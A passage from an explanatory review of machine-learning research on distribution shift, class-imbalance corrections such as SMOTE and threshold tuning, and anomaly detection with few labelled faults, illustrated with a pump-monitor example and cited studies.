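Every program appears on two maps. One groups programs by structure, using fragments of their formulas, and the other by behaviour, using the shapes of their output curves. For example, x·(x + x) and x·x + x·x have different structures but identical behaviour.

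To test support shift, the researchers drew a boundary around the centre of each map, enclosing 80% of the programs. They trained networks only on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on new programs from inside and outside it.

| Map used for the boundary | Attempts allowed | Solved inside | Solved outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |
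| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |

Unfamiliar structure cut first-attempt success by about 30%, while unfamiliar behaviour made no difference. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the networks can produce new behaviour by combining familiar structures, but do worse when the structure is new.

This experiment has no equivalent of the comparison in the FourCastNet study, because no network trained on programs from outside the structural boundary was given the same test. Those programs may therefore be harder to solve than the ones inside it. If so, length is probably not the reason, because in a separate analysis the share of programs solved was roughly the same for short and long ones.

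The scoring may also understate the problem, because an answer counts as correct if its outputs match, however it is written. A network can therefore sometimes solve a program with an unfamiliar structure by writing a familiar one that does the same thing. In a stricter version, Voigt and colleagues removed these alternatives from the training data by keeping only the shortest program for each behaviour. Unfamiliar structure then cut first-attempt success by 56%, while unfamiliar behaviour still did not reduce it. However, the success rates were all below 0.5%, so these comparisons are based on a handful of solved programs. The training set was also ten times smaller, so the loss of alternatives may not be the only cause of the overall drop in success.

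### When only the proportions change

Voigt and colleagues tested density shift separately. They drew three training sets from the same 7 million programs. One spread its examples evenly over the map of structures and another over the map of behaviours. The third, which they call diverse, gave each distinct behaviour an equal chance of being sampled and included different programs that produce it. They tested each network on new programs sampled in all three ways. The table shows each network's first-attempt success.

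| Training sample | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Even over behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Even over structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Diverse sampling gave steady results on all three tests and even beat the structure sample on the structure test. But the behaviour sample is much better for engineers who know their inputs will resemble the behaviour test.

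The paper's supplement shows the diverse set clustering near the centre of both maps, while the other two sets reach further into the sparse edges. The diverse set's advantage therefore can't come from spreading examples as widely as possible on one map. Voigt and colleagues attribute it to variety in both structure and behaviour, which leaves most test programs with a close neighbour in the training set.

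A density shift can also reduce performance more than a support shift. The network trained evenly over behaviours fell from 30.5% on its own kind of test to 9.9% on the diverse test, a drop of two-thirds, although its training excluded no region. Excluding the outer structures altogether lowered the score by less than a third. The diverse test is probably not much harder in itself, because the diverse network scored about the same on both tests.

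Larger networks did better in every test, but each gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the networks grew, and giving the networks ten attempts did not close it. Most failures were near misses, in that only 20 to 26 of every 1,000 test programs failed because the network produced an invalid formula, and many wrong answers had outputs close to the right ones.

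When the test programs came from a different distribution from the training set, the programs that the networks solved were closer on average to their nearest training example than those they failed to solve. There was almost no difference in distance when the training and test programs both came from the diverse distribution. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks mostly adapt programs from the training set, though nearby programs could also be easier for other reasons.

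These networks were small, with at most eight layers, and worked on short formulas in one variable. They produced each answer directly, whereas many current systems work through intermediate steps or test and revise their answers. The scaling trend describes networks of this kind and size and can't be extended to large language models.

### Whether familiar parts explain the results

One explanation for these mixed results is that models succeed in a withheld region when they can assemble the answer from parts they have learned. The table compares what each experiment withheld with what it kept in the training data. It includes two earlier examples, the bird photographs and the small language models that learned addition.

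| Withheld | Still in the training data | Result in the withheld region |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tropical storms everywhere | Weak tropical storms, strong mid-latitude storms | Failure |
| Strong tropical storms in one ocean basin | Strong tropical storms in other basins | Partial success |
| Unfamiliar program behaviours | Familiar structures | No loss |
| Unfamiliar program structures | Every operation | Success down by about 30% |
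| Pairs of bird class and attribute | The class and the attribute separately | No clear loss |
| Three-digit additions | Every digit-by-digit rule | Failure |

The explanation fits the basin experiment, the program behaviours and the birds. But the training data in the other three cases also contained familiar parts. FourCastNet was trained on low pressures and strong winds, the program-writing networks on every operation, and the addition models on every rule for adding digits.

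A narrower version of this claim fits the results better, namely that the model needs to have seen how the parts work together. The networks trained without strong tropical storms had seen low pressure, but not how it relates to wind in a tropical storm. Similarly, a program with an unfamiliar structure combines known operations in new ways. But even the narrower claim does not easily explain the addition results, because the two-digit sums already included carrying. So having the right parts in the data may be necessary, but it is not always enough for a network to learn to reuse them.

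The explanation is also easy to apply in hindsight, because researchers can usually find something familiar in a test the model passed and something new in one it failed. Before the FourCastNet experiment, researchers could reasonably have expected the mid-latitude storms to help.

The basin experiment is the best evidence because it changes which strong storms are in the training data while keeping the test the same. Networks trained on strong storms from all basins forecast the Western Pacific test storms best, followed by those trained on strong storms only from other basins, and then those trained on no strong storms. Researchers could test this more precisely by adding the strong storms from other basins back a few at a time and predicting in advance which ones should help.

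In the pump example, a second pump that has already run at 90% load corresponds to another basin. Its records could help a model predict the first pump's vibration at that load, but only if load causes vibration in the same way in both pumps. If the second pump has a different mounting and resonates at a different speed, its records may help as little as the mid-latitude storms helped FourCastNet.

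## Experiments that vary the class ratio or try to correct it

Experiments on class balance keep some examples of each class and vary their number or weight, whereas the experiments on storms and programs removed every example of a region. Most class-balance experiments bear on whether to correct the training data when a class is rare, or to leave the data alone and move the decision threshold.

### Changing only the ratio

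Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué took a genomic dataset with two classes of equal size and removed records from one class to produce eight ratios from 1:1 to 100:1. Their introduction mentions ratios up to 400:1, but they report no experiments above 100:1. At each ratio they trained seven kinds of classifier and measured recall, the share of minority cases a classifier identifies.

Four of the classifiers, including logistic regression, assume a fixed mathematical form for the boundary or the data. Their recall fell from 0.75–0.80 with equal classes to almost zero at 20 to 1. Recall fell more slowly for the three more flexible classifiers, and a random forest still identified a few minority cases at 100 to 1. Precision, the share of minority-class predictions that are correct, rose for most of the models, because a model that seldom predicts the minority class does so only in the clearest cases.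 A threshold that moves towards the minority class would produce this combination of lower recall and higher precision.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of minority examples, because removing records changes both. In one comparison with 400 training records, a ratio of 100 to 1 left at most four minority examples, and logistic regression identified no minority cases. A cleaner design would keep the minority examples fixed and add majority ones. The number of minority examples probably matters independently of the ratio, as it did in the training runs by Mustapha and colleagues.

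The paper's results on class overlap come from its formulas, because the genomic experiment did not vary overlap. As in the pump example, imbalance does less harm when the classes are easier to separate. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué define a "catastrophic" ratio, exp(Δ²κ/2), where Δ is the distance between the classes and κ is the number of records per feature. By their formula, the ideal classifier still catches half of the minority cases at this ratio. Their table gives an average recall of 0.24 to 0.34 beyond it, although they state that the ideal classifier then assigns every case to the majority.

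### How the corrections work

Random undersampling discards records from the majority class until the classes are the same size. For the pump, it would keep 100 of the 9,900 normal records. Random oversampling draws fault records repeatedly until there are 9,900 of them. A mixed strategy might keep 1,000 normal records and include each fault record ten times.

Class weighting multiplies the loss on each fault by 99 and leaves the records unchanged. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Restoring balance* that this is theoretically equivalent to random oversampling.

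SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new minority records. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) introduced it in *SMOTE*. The algorithm takes a minority record xᵢ, finds its nearest minority neighbours (usually five), picks one of them, xⱼ, at random, and places a new record on the line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + u(xⱼ − xᵢ), with u drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

Suppose one fault occurred at 30% load and 50% speed, and a neighbouring fault at 40% load and 70% speed. With u = 0.25, the synthetic fault is at 32.5% load and 55% speed.

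The last two corrections change only how engineers use the model's output. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's score. For the pump, if p is the model's original probability of a fault, this raises the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by ln 99, or about 4.6. The monitor then reports a fault whenever p exceeds 1%. Moving the threshold from 50% to 1% gives the same decisions. Logit adjustment is more convenient with many classes because it shifts each class's score by its own amount.

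The threshold can also reflect how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. If a missed fault is c times as bad, the monitor should report a fault when p exceeds 1/(1 + c). A threshold of 10% therefore suits a user who would accept up to nine false alarms for each fault caught.

### Why SMOTE cannot reach an unsampled region

A synthetic record's load always lies between the loads of the two records that produced it. No fault record has a load above 80%, so no synthetic one can either. More generally, every synthetic record lies inside the convex hull of the known minority records.

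SMOTE can fill some of the pump's empty cells at lower load, but its "fault" label there is an assumption. If worn bearings occur at low speed and leaking seals at high speed, the records SMOTE creates between them may describe a healthy pump. Some later variants let u go below 0 or above 1, which places records beyond the known ones and makes their label a guess about a region with no data.

Interpolation also understates how much the minority class varies. If SMOTE drew xⱼ at random from the whole class, the variance of the synthetic records would be the original variance multiplied by the average of (1 − u)² + u², which is two-thirds. Choosing close neighbours reduces this effect when the class has many records and few features. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on high-dimensional data in which SMOTE left the class averages unchanged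 but reduced the variability. It also describes a proof that the density of synthetic records vanishes near the edge of the minority class's range, so SMOTE helps least there.

### What balancing does to predicted probabilities

A model trained on balanced data learns that half of all cases belong to the minority. If the true ratio is r, its log-odds for the minority class are too high by about ln r, so a true probability p becomes

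p′ = rp / (rp + 1 − p).

At the pump's ratio of 99 to 1, a fault probability of 1% becomes 50%, and a probability of 10% becomes 92%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this distortion in logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios, each 2,000 times, and compared uncorrected training data with undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. Without correction, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. With correction, it was close to −ln r:

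| Share of cases with the event | −ln r | Median intercept after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

They also predicted ovarian cancer from age, tumour size and one feature of the tumour's structure in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.79–0.80 with or without correction for class imbalance. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected model detected 31% of cancers. Either correcting the data or lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised this to 69–75%, and the two methods produced similar numbers of false alarms.

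The corrected models would have led to overtreatment. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit of referring patients whose predicted risk was at least t as (TP − FP·t/(1 − t))/N, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients. At t = 30%, the corrected models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better.

Most of the distortion is a constant shift in the log-odds, which engineers can remove by recalibrating. In the simulations, recalibrating brought the median intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03. But SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also made the predictions too extreme, which adding a constant cannot correct.

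### Whether the harm extends beyond logistic regression

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the test with six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios. Corrected models consistently overestimated risk. The main exception was random forests trained on oversampled data, which were often well calibrated in the simulations but not when predicting deaths among intensive-care patients from real records.

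The predicted probabilities also usually became less accurate overall. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. When 2% of cases had events, four uncorrected algorithms had a median score of 0.02, compared with 0.17–0.22 after undersampling. A model that predicted zero risk for everybody would also have scored 0.02, so these scores show that undersampling did harm, but not that the uncorrected models are useful.

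Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested the corrections on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Changes in ROC-AUC were small and mostly negative, while Brier scores worsened, typically rising by 0.029 to 0.080. The increase depended on the method and the model. Logistic regression's Brier score on coronary artery disease rose from 0.089 to 0.198 with SMOTE and 0.212 with undersampling. The score for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rose on undiagnosed diabetes from 0.027 to only 0.043 with SMOTE but to 0.184 with undersampling.

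Liu (2026) found a similar difference in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, which tested two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets. SMOTE increased the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, by only 0.009, and Liu judged its gains in ranking usually outweighed this increase. Undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with a class ratio of 70 to 1. Recalibration on labelled data reduced the error by up to 66% and barely worsened ranking. A correction calculated from the class ratio alone worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE, which changes what the minority class looks like as well as how common it is.

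### The case for correcting the data

Corrections often improve minority recall greatly, and some experiments suggest that they do more than shift the threshold. Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE plus undersampling with a decision tree whose bias towards the minority class they adjusted directly. On a dataset of speech sounds, SMOTE plus undersampling caught more minority cases at every false-alarm rate. Shifting the threshold only moves a model along its own ROC curve, so it could not produce that result. However, the comparison used only one dataset and one fairly weak classifier.

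A much larger benchmark from 2019, which Intharah and colleagues review, tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four classifiers. SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The benchmark included no strong tree ensembles.

Even the clinical simulations partly support correction. When only 2% of cases had the event, all four resampling methods improved ranking for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost. In the main scenario, the training set had only about 36 events. After recalibration, undersampling sometimes gave support vector machines and random forests a small advantage in both ranking and calibration.

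Loffredo and colleagues derived the balanced accuracy of linear classifiers with many features theoretically. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on the minority class and its accuracy on the majority class. A mixture of undersampling and oversampling worked best when the imbalance was severe, and oversampling alone worked best when it was milder. Undersampling alone was never the best way to balance the data. Experiments on images of handwritten digits gave the same pattern.

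These results do not show that moving the threshold would have worked less well. The theory calculates balanced accuracy at the classifier's own threshold, so moving that threshold can raise the score. Loffredo and colleagues also found that imbalance mainly affects the constant term that sets the threshold, and that ROC-AUC, which does not depend on this term, is rather insensitive to imbalance.

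Margin rebalancing has a similar limitation, because it only moves the threshold. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues with 100 records and 200 features, an ordinary support vector machine missed almost all minority cases as they became rarer. Making the minority class's margin τ times as wide as the majority's can even out the error rates, by changing the classifier's constant to

β₀(τ) = β₀(1) + κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1),

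where κ is here the original margin. With τ = 10, for example, the constant rises by 82% of the margin. Engineers could make the same change after training.

### Comparisons with a tuned threshold

In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) used F1 scores to compare balancing the classes with tuning the decision threshold. With the threshold fixed at 50%, balancing considerably improved every classifier. After they optimised the threshold, balancing helped only the weak classifiers, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The strongest classifiers, XGBoost and CatBoost, did best with an optimised threshold and no balancing.

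Intharah and colleagues reached a similar result in a benchmark of 42 tasks. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of pairings of a dataset and a classifier on G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and the share of majority cases classified correctly. It did so in 49.7% of pairings on ROC-AUC, about what chance would give, and in only 34.3% on PR-AUC, which summarises precision at every level of recall. For random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by a median of about 0.04. Class weights did no better or worse than SMOTE with these two algorithms.

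Papers that propose new resampling methods report more favourable results. Of the 69 such studies Intharah and colleagues examined, 68 reported their own method as the best overall. Nearly half of all 71 studies in the audit chose settings using results on the evaluation data, and only one compared its method with plain class weighting.

Some reported gains come from mistakenly applying SMOTE before splitting the data. A synthetic training record can then lie between a training record and a test record, which leaks information about the test set into training. Of the 110 applications that Intharah and colleagues read in full, 46 resampled the whole dataset before the split. They also cite an analysis of more than 20 studies on premature birth, which found that the studies' near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split first.

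### How the choice of score decides the winner

The pump monitor with overlapping classes shows why researchers can agree on the results and still disagree about correction. Its threshold of 3.30 makes the fewest errors, while a threshold of 1 treats the two classes equally:

| Measure | Threshold of 3.30 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 10 | 84 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 normal records | 5 | 1,570 |
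| Accuracy | 99% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 84% |
| Precision | 67% | 5% |
| F1 score | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two columns use identical scores and probabilities. Lowering the threshold greatly improves balanced accuracy, reduces F1 and leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, so researchers who compare different metrics would reach different conclusions about its effect.

Clinical researchers usually need probabilities, because different patients and hospitals may choose different thresholds. Damaged calibration is therefore a serious problem for them. Loffredo and colleagues want a classifier that recognises both classes equally well, and they regard ROC-AUC as misleading because it leaves out the term that imbalance affects most. If the pump's operators only want an alarm, they can accept distorted probabilities, but they still have to decide how many false alarms they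 would accept to avoid one missed fault. Balancing the classes fixes this trade-off by treating a missed fault as r times as bad as a false alarm.

Even after allowing for these goals, researchers disagree about whether correcting for class imbalance improves a model's ranking of cases. It sometimes does for support vector machines and single decision trees, but there is little sign of a general benefit for logistic regression and boosted trees. Engineers can test this for their own model by comparing ROC-AUC and PR-AUC with and without correction on test data that keep the natural class ratio.

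### Rare subgroups inside a balanced class

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Engineers need it when a class contains rare subtypes, because class-level scores can hide failures on them. For example, if cracked impellers make up 1% of pump faults, a monitor that misses all of them but catches every other fault has a recall of 99% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

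Balancing the classes does not solve this problem. To give equal weight to the three fault types (90 bearing faults, nine seal faults and one impeller fault), the engineers would have to repeat each bearing record about 37 times, each seal record about 367 times and the impeller record 3,300 times. They would also need to know the type of every fault. SMOTE could not help either, because the impeller record has no neighbour of its own type, and every synthetic record made from it would blend it with a bearing or seal fault.

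Discarding data may be more useful for this goal, although it damages predicted probabilities the most. A 2023 paper by Kamalika Chaudhuri and colleagues examines why throwing away data improves worst-group error. Loffredo and colleagues also observed that balancing removes the decision boundary's bias towards the majority class, and they cite the 2023 paper for the same observation.

Class-level oversampling could also worsen differences between groups of patients. Intharah and colleagues found five medical studies that compared these differences with and without oversampling. Four found no harm and one had mixed results.

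### Pretrained models

A pretrained model may already have useful features for a rare class. Loffredo and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, to sort small photographs into two classes. The model was more accurate when the classes were the same size than when one had a tenth as many images as the other, so pretraining did not remove the effect of imbalance. The experiment did not compare balancing the training set with moving the classification threshold.

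Research on image networks around 2020 suggested correcting for class imbalance only in the last layer. Intharah and colleagues describe a method that learns features from data with the natural class proportions, then retrains only the classifier on balanced samples. Its developers reported better results than with balancing from the start. Later work found that networks trained on very uneven classes remained overconfident even with this kind of two-stage training.

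For tabular data, the most direct recent evidence concerns TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. It uses a new table's labelled rows to predict the missing labels, without further training. Andersen and colleagues used it to predict raised ketone levels in people with type 1 diabetes, from 1,768 measurements. They tested three resampling methods. None improved TabPFN's ROC-AUC of 0.78, and all worsened its Brier score, from 0.140 to between 0.158 and 0.193.

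Intharah and colleagues tested a newer version, TabPFN-3.5, on 38 tasks. SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, and raised its Brier score by 0.012. Without resampling, TabPFN ranked cases better than random forests and gradient boosting, whether or not those models used SMOTE. They also cite a 2026 study of TabPFN-2.5 in which moving the threshold worked better on two-class tasks than undersampling, oversampling or adding synthetic records. That study attributes this to the model's well-calibrated probabilities, which make it easy to choose a good threshold.

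## Tests of detectors for rare anomalies

An anomaly is a record of something abnormal, such as a pump fault, a fraudulent payment or a decayed railway sleeper. Anomaly detection faces both class imbalance and poor input coverage, because known anomalies are few and the next one may resemble none of them. The pump's 100 fault records show worn bearings, leaking seals and a cracked impeller. If the motor winding burns out next, the monitor will have 100 examples of faults but none like this one.

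Anomalies therefore do not form a single class that occupies one region. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* that the more kinds of defect are possible, the less likely the defects as a whole are to follow a single bell curve. In *Few-shot 1/a Anomalies Feedback*, Yasuno (2023) grouped images of sound and decayed wooden sleepers by similarity, and the images formed ten clusters instead of two.

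### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all records that are faults. If a monitor catches a share R of faults and raises false alarms on a share F of normal records, then at a base rate of π

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

At the pump's base rate of 1%, a threshold of 1 catches 84 of the 100 faults but raises about 1,570 false alarms, so operators would check about 20 alarms for each fault they find. A threshold of 3.30 raises about 5 false alarms but catches only about 10 of the faults.

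R and F stay the same when the mix of records changes, but precision does not:

| Share of records that are faults | Precision, threshold of 1 | Precision, threshold of 3.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 37% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 17% |

To catch 84 faults and have half of its alarms be correct, the monitor could raise at most 84 false alarms on 9,900 normal records, a rate of 0.85%. No threshold achieves this with the pump's current readings, because the class means are two standard deviations apart and would have to be about 3.4 standard deviations apart.

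Khazaei, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *H-Alpha Anomalyzer*, tested detectors of corrupted telescope images of the Sun. On 200 corrupted and 200 normal images, a support vector machine caught 194 corrupted ones with 3 false alarms, a precision of 98%. When they increased the number of normal images to 1,000, it raised 77 false alarms and its precision fell to 72%. At the original false-alarm rate, it would have raised 15, for a precision of 93%.

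The base rate accounts for only part of that drop. The added images came from later years, and all 77 false alarms showed a bright ring around the Sun that image processing had left behind. This suggests that the training set also covered normal images poorly.

### Learning the faults or learning normal operation

A supervised detector learns a boundary between normal records and known faults, while a normal-only detector learns from normal records alone and reports anything that differs enough from them. One simple normal-only detector scores a record by its distance to its nearest normal neighbours. Another, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to place normal records close to a central point and scores new records by their distance from that point. Researchers call normal-only detectors "one-class", "unsupervised" or "semi-supervised".

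If a detector is trained only on normal records, engineers can set its threshold without any fault records, for example at the score that 1% of held-back normal records exceed. The detector can also catch a kind of fault that nobody has recorded, provided the fault changes the readings it uses.

A detector trained only on normal data also flags healthy operation that its training data lacks. If the pump runs well at 90% load, the monitor may raise an alarm because no normal record lies above 80%. It also has no information about which departures from normal matter.

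Detectors trained only on normal data can perform very differently. On the larger solar test, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal images caught 183 of the 200 corrupted images and raised 23 false alarms. A one-class support vector machine caught all 200 but raised 375 false alarms.

### How a few labelled anomalies can bias a detector

Adding known faults to the training data can make a detector worse at finding other kinds. Suppose the pump monitor uses vibration and pressure. Normal readings of the two are independent, and each is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Worn bearings raise vibration by three standard deviations, and leaking seals lower pressure by three. The engineers accept false alarms on 1% of normal records.

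A monitor trained only on normal readings, which reports any reading more than 3.03 from the centre, catches about 55% of each kind of fault. A supervised monitor trained only on bearing faults learns to use vibration alone and reports values above 2.33. It catches 75% of bearing faults but only 1% of leaking seals, which is no higher than its false-alarm rate. If these are the only two kinds of fault, the supervised monitor catches more overall only when more than about 73% of future faults are bearing faults.

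Some methods try to get the benefit of labels without this loss. Deep SAD (*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, 2019) extends Deep SVDD by also pushing labelled anomalies away from the centre. Ye, Chen and Zheng tested the effect of these labels in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021). They gave Deep SAD labelled examples of one class of anomaly, then measured both detectors' recall on every other class.

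In a test on recordings of radio spectrum misuse, Deep SAD, which was trained with one labelled anomaly, had a recall of over 93% on that anomaly and a similar one. Deep SVDD, which uses no labels, had almost zero recall on these. But on two dissimilar anomalies, Deep SAD's recall was more than 50% lower than Deep SVDD's.

The harm appeared mainly when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. With photographs of tops as the normal class, labelled shirts improved recall on pullovers but reduced it on some dissimilar items. Labelled sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised recall to at least 80% on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags and changed little elsewhere. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data cause larger changes in how the detector scores all inputs. Labelling both shirts and sneakers improved recall on most classes, but recall on trousers still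 fell in all three mixtures tested.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) found a similar bias in a fully supervised classifier on coloured digits. When the only anomalies in its training data were blue, the classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.75 across anomalies of all colours, compared with 0.98 for a detector trained without any of the true anomalies.

### How many known faults make labels worthwhile

Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on simulated industrial data. Healthy records formed three clusters, and faults came from about 200 small clusters arranged in a shell around the healthy ones. One version of the data had two features and the other had ten. The training sets had 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 records, of which 0.5% were faults (about 5, 10, 25 or 50). The researchers ran 100 simulations for each training set size in each version. They removed the faults before training the detectors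 they call unsupervised, so those detectors learned only from healthy records.

Normal-only detectors ranked highest with 5, 10 and 25 faults, and detectors that use labels ranked highest with 50. A second set of simulations varied the number of faults and the total number of records separately:

| Faults in training | Best type, two features | Best type, ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20 | Normal-only | Normal-only |
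| 25–30 | Normal-only, with one exception | Normal-only |
| 40 | Supervised, except with 10,000 records | Combined |
| 50–80 | Supervised | Combined |

The leading combined method, XGBOD, feeds scores from detectors trained only on normal data into a set of decision trees trained on labelled data. Adding more healthy records made little difference, so the number of faults mattered more than the imbalance ratio.

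For a small dataset, the main advantage of a detector trained only on normal data is reliability. With ten features and five faults, the middle 95% of runs had a ROC-AUC of 0.954 to 0.975 for the nearest-neighbour detector and 0.355 to 0.922 for a supervised support vector machine. With 50 faults, the range was 0.969 to 0.974 for the nearest-neighbour detector and 0.967 to 0.981 for XGBOD, so labels improved ROC-AUC by less than 0.01 even at the top of the range.

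The changeover at 30 to 50 faults is a rough guide at best. For each run in the second set, Wheat and colleagues used the best test score within each type of detector, but engineers cannot know in advance which detector will score best. Choosing by cross-validation was risky with only five faults. In the two-feature version, the chosen detector's ROC-AUC was up to 48 points lower on the test data than in validation, compared with about 4 points with 50 faults.

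The simulated faults may also have been more regular than real ones. The 50 training faults came from at most 50 of the roughly 200 clusters, so most clusters had no training example. But all the clusters lay on the same shell, so a detector could recognise new faults that fell between known ones. A burnt-out motor winding may lie far from the pump's known faults, so labels could help less in such cases than the simulation suggests.

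Half of the records in each test set were faults, so precision on these tests does not predict precision in use. In the ten-feature version, a detector that knows the true distributions catches 85% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy records. Its precision would be 99% on the test set but 30% at the training data's fault rate of 0.5%.

Yasuno's sleeper study shows the effect of fault numbers on real photographs. He trained a neural network on 1,300 images of sound sleepers and between 1 and 1,300 images of decayed ones, then tested it on 400 of each. The last column below converts his recall and precision to a railway where 1% of sleepers are decayed:

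| Decayed sleepers in training | ROC-AUC | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% decayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 0.946 | 84% | 5% |
| 81 | 0.910 | 84% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.872 | 76% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.805 | 76% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.614 | 57% | 1% |

Increasing the number of decayed images from 1 to 81 raised ROC-AUC by 0.30, while the next 1,219 added less than 0.04. Small differences are probably noise, since 650 decayed images gave a slightly lower score than 325. The number of sound images never changed, so the study cannot separate the effect of the class ratio from that of the number of decayed images, but Wheat and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters more.

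The number of examples needed also varied widely between tasks. With ten anomalous images, the same approach reached 0.984 on malaria-infected blood cells but only 0.634 on defects in five kinds of packaged or assembled product, which can go wrong in many more ways than ten images can show.

### Tests on kinds of anomaly absent from training

A single score over all anomalies can hide failure on new kinds, so some recent benchmarks control which kinds the detector has seen. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, gave detectors ten labelled examples of every kind of anomaly, then repeated the test with ten examples of only one kind. The table shows ROC-AUC for their own method, IMPACT, for an earlier one, WSAD-DT, and for the best of seven detectors that use no labelled anomalies:

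| Data | Best without labels | WSAD-DT, all kinds | WSAD-DT, one kind | IMPACT, all kinds | IMPACT, one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.745 | 0.852 | 0.733 | 0.920 | 0.819 |
| Digits | 0.578 | 0.644 | 0.642 | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| Heart recordings | 0.632 | 0.658 | 0.616 | 0.670 | 0.625 |
| Seizure recordings | 0.663 | 0.787 | 0.600 | 0.829 | 0.757 |

When trained with labels for every kind of anomaly, WSAD-DT and IMPACT both beat the best detector without labels on all four datasets. With labels for only one kind, WSAD-DT did worse than that detector on three datasets and IMPACT did worse on one. IMPACT also trains on artificial anomalies, which it makes by altering the internal features of borderline normal records. Without these artificial anomalies, its score on seizure data with labels for one kind dropped from 0.757 to 0.609.

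Labelling only one kind of anomaly in this comparison also reduces the total number of labels, so part of the decline may come from having fewer labelled examples. A fairer control would spread the same number of labels over all kinds. The detectors without labels were also at a disadvantage, because 2% of the supposedly normal training records were anomalies.

*Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests detectors on an industrial benchmark of three-dimensional scans. The test sets contain only normal objects and kinds of defect absent from the training data, so good results on known defects cannot raise the score.

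Even with a suitable test set, the way researchers choose the final model can inflate results. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that look for anomalies in networks of linked items, using 50 labelled anomalies of one kind. Published scores in this field typically come from the point in training that gave the best test result, which nobody can identify in real use. This practice added 0.045 to 0.080 to the ROC-AUC of Hossain and colleagues' own detector on three networks, and 0.178 on one of them when they counted only unseen kinds of anomaly. Of the 14 differences between their detector and two rivals, 13 were smaller than 0.045.

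The anomalies in those three networks were ordinary small classes that researchers had relabelled as anomalous. On three networks with real fraud, the inflation was at most 0.014. Training the detector on its own confident predictions improved results by 0.038 to 0.065 on the relabelled networks but did not improve them on the fraud networks. The fraud networks do not divide fraud into kinds, so researchers cannot use them to measure how well a detector finds a new kind.

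The pump's engineers can run a similar test by leaving one kind of fault out of training at a time. They could train the monitor on bearing and impeller faults, set the threshold on normal records, and count how many of the nine leaking seals it detects. With only nine seals, each one changes recall by 11 percentage points, and the same test for cracked impellers would have only one record.

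## How accuracy follows frequency in large training corpora

The pretraining corpora of large language and image models are too big for anyone to examine in full, unlike the pump's 10,000 records, in which engineers can list every fault. These corpora come mostly from the web, where a few subjects appear constantly and most appear rarely. Researchers count how often a fact, object or language occurs in a corpus, then compare the counts with the trained model's accuracy.

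### Counting facts and objects

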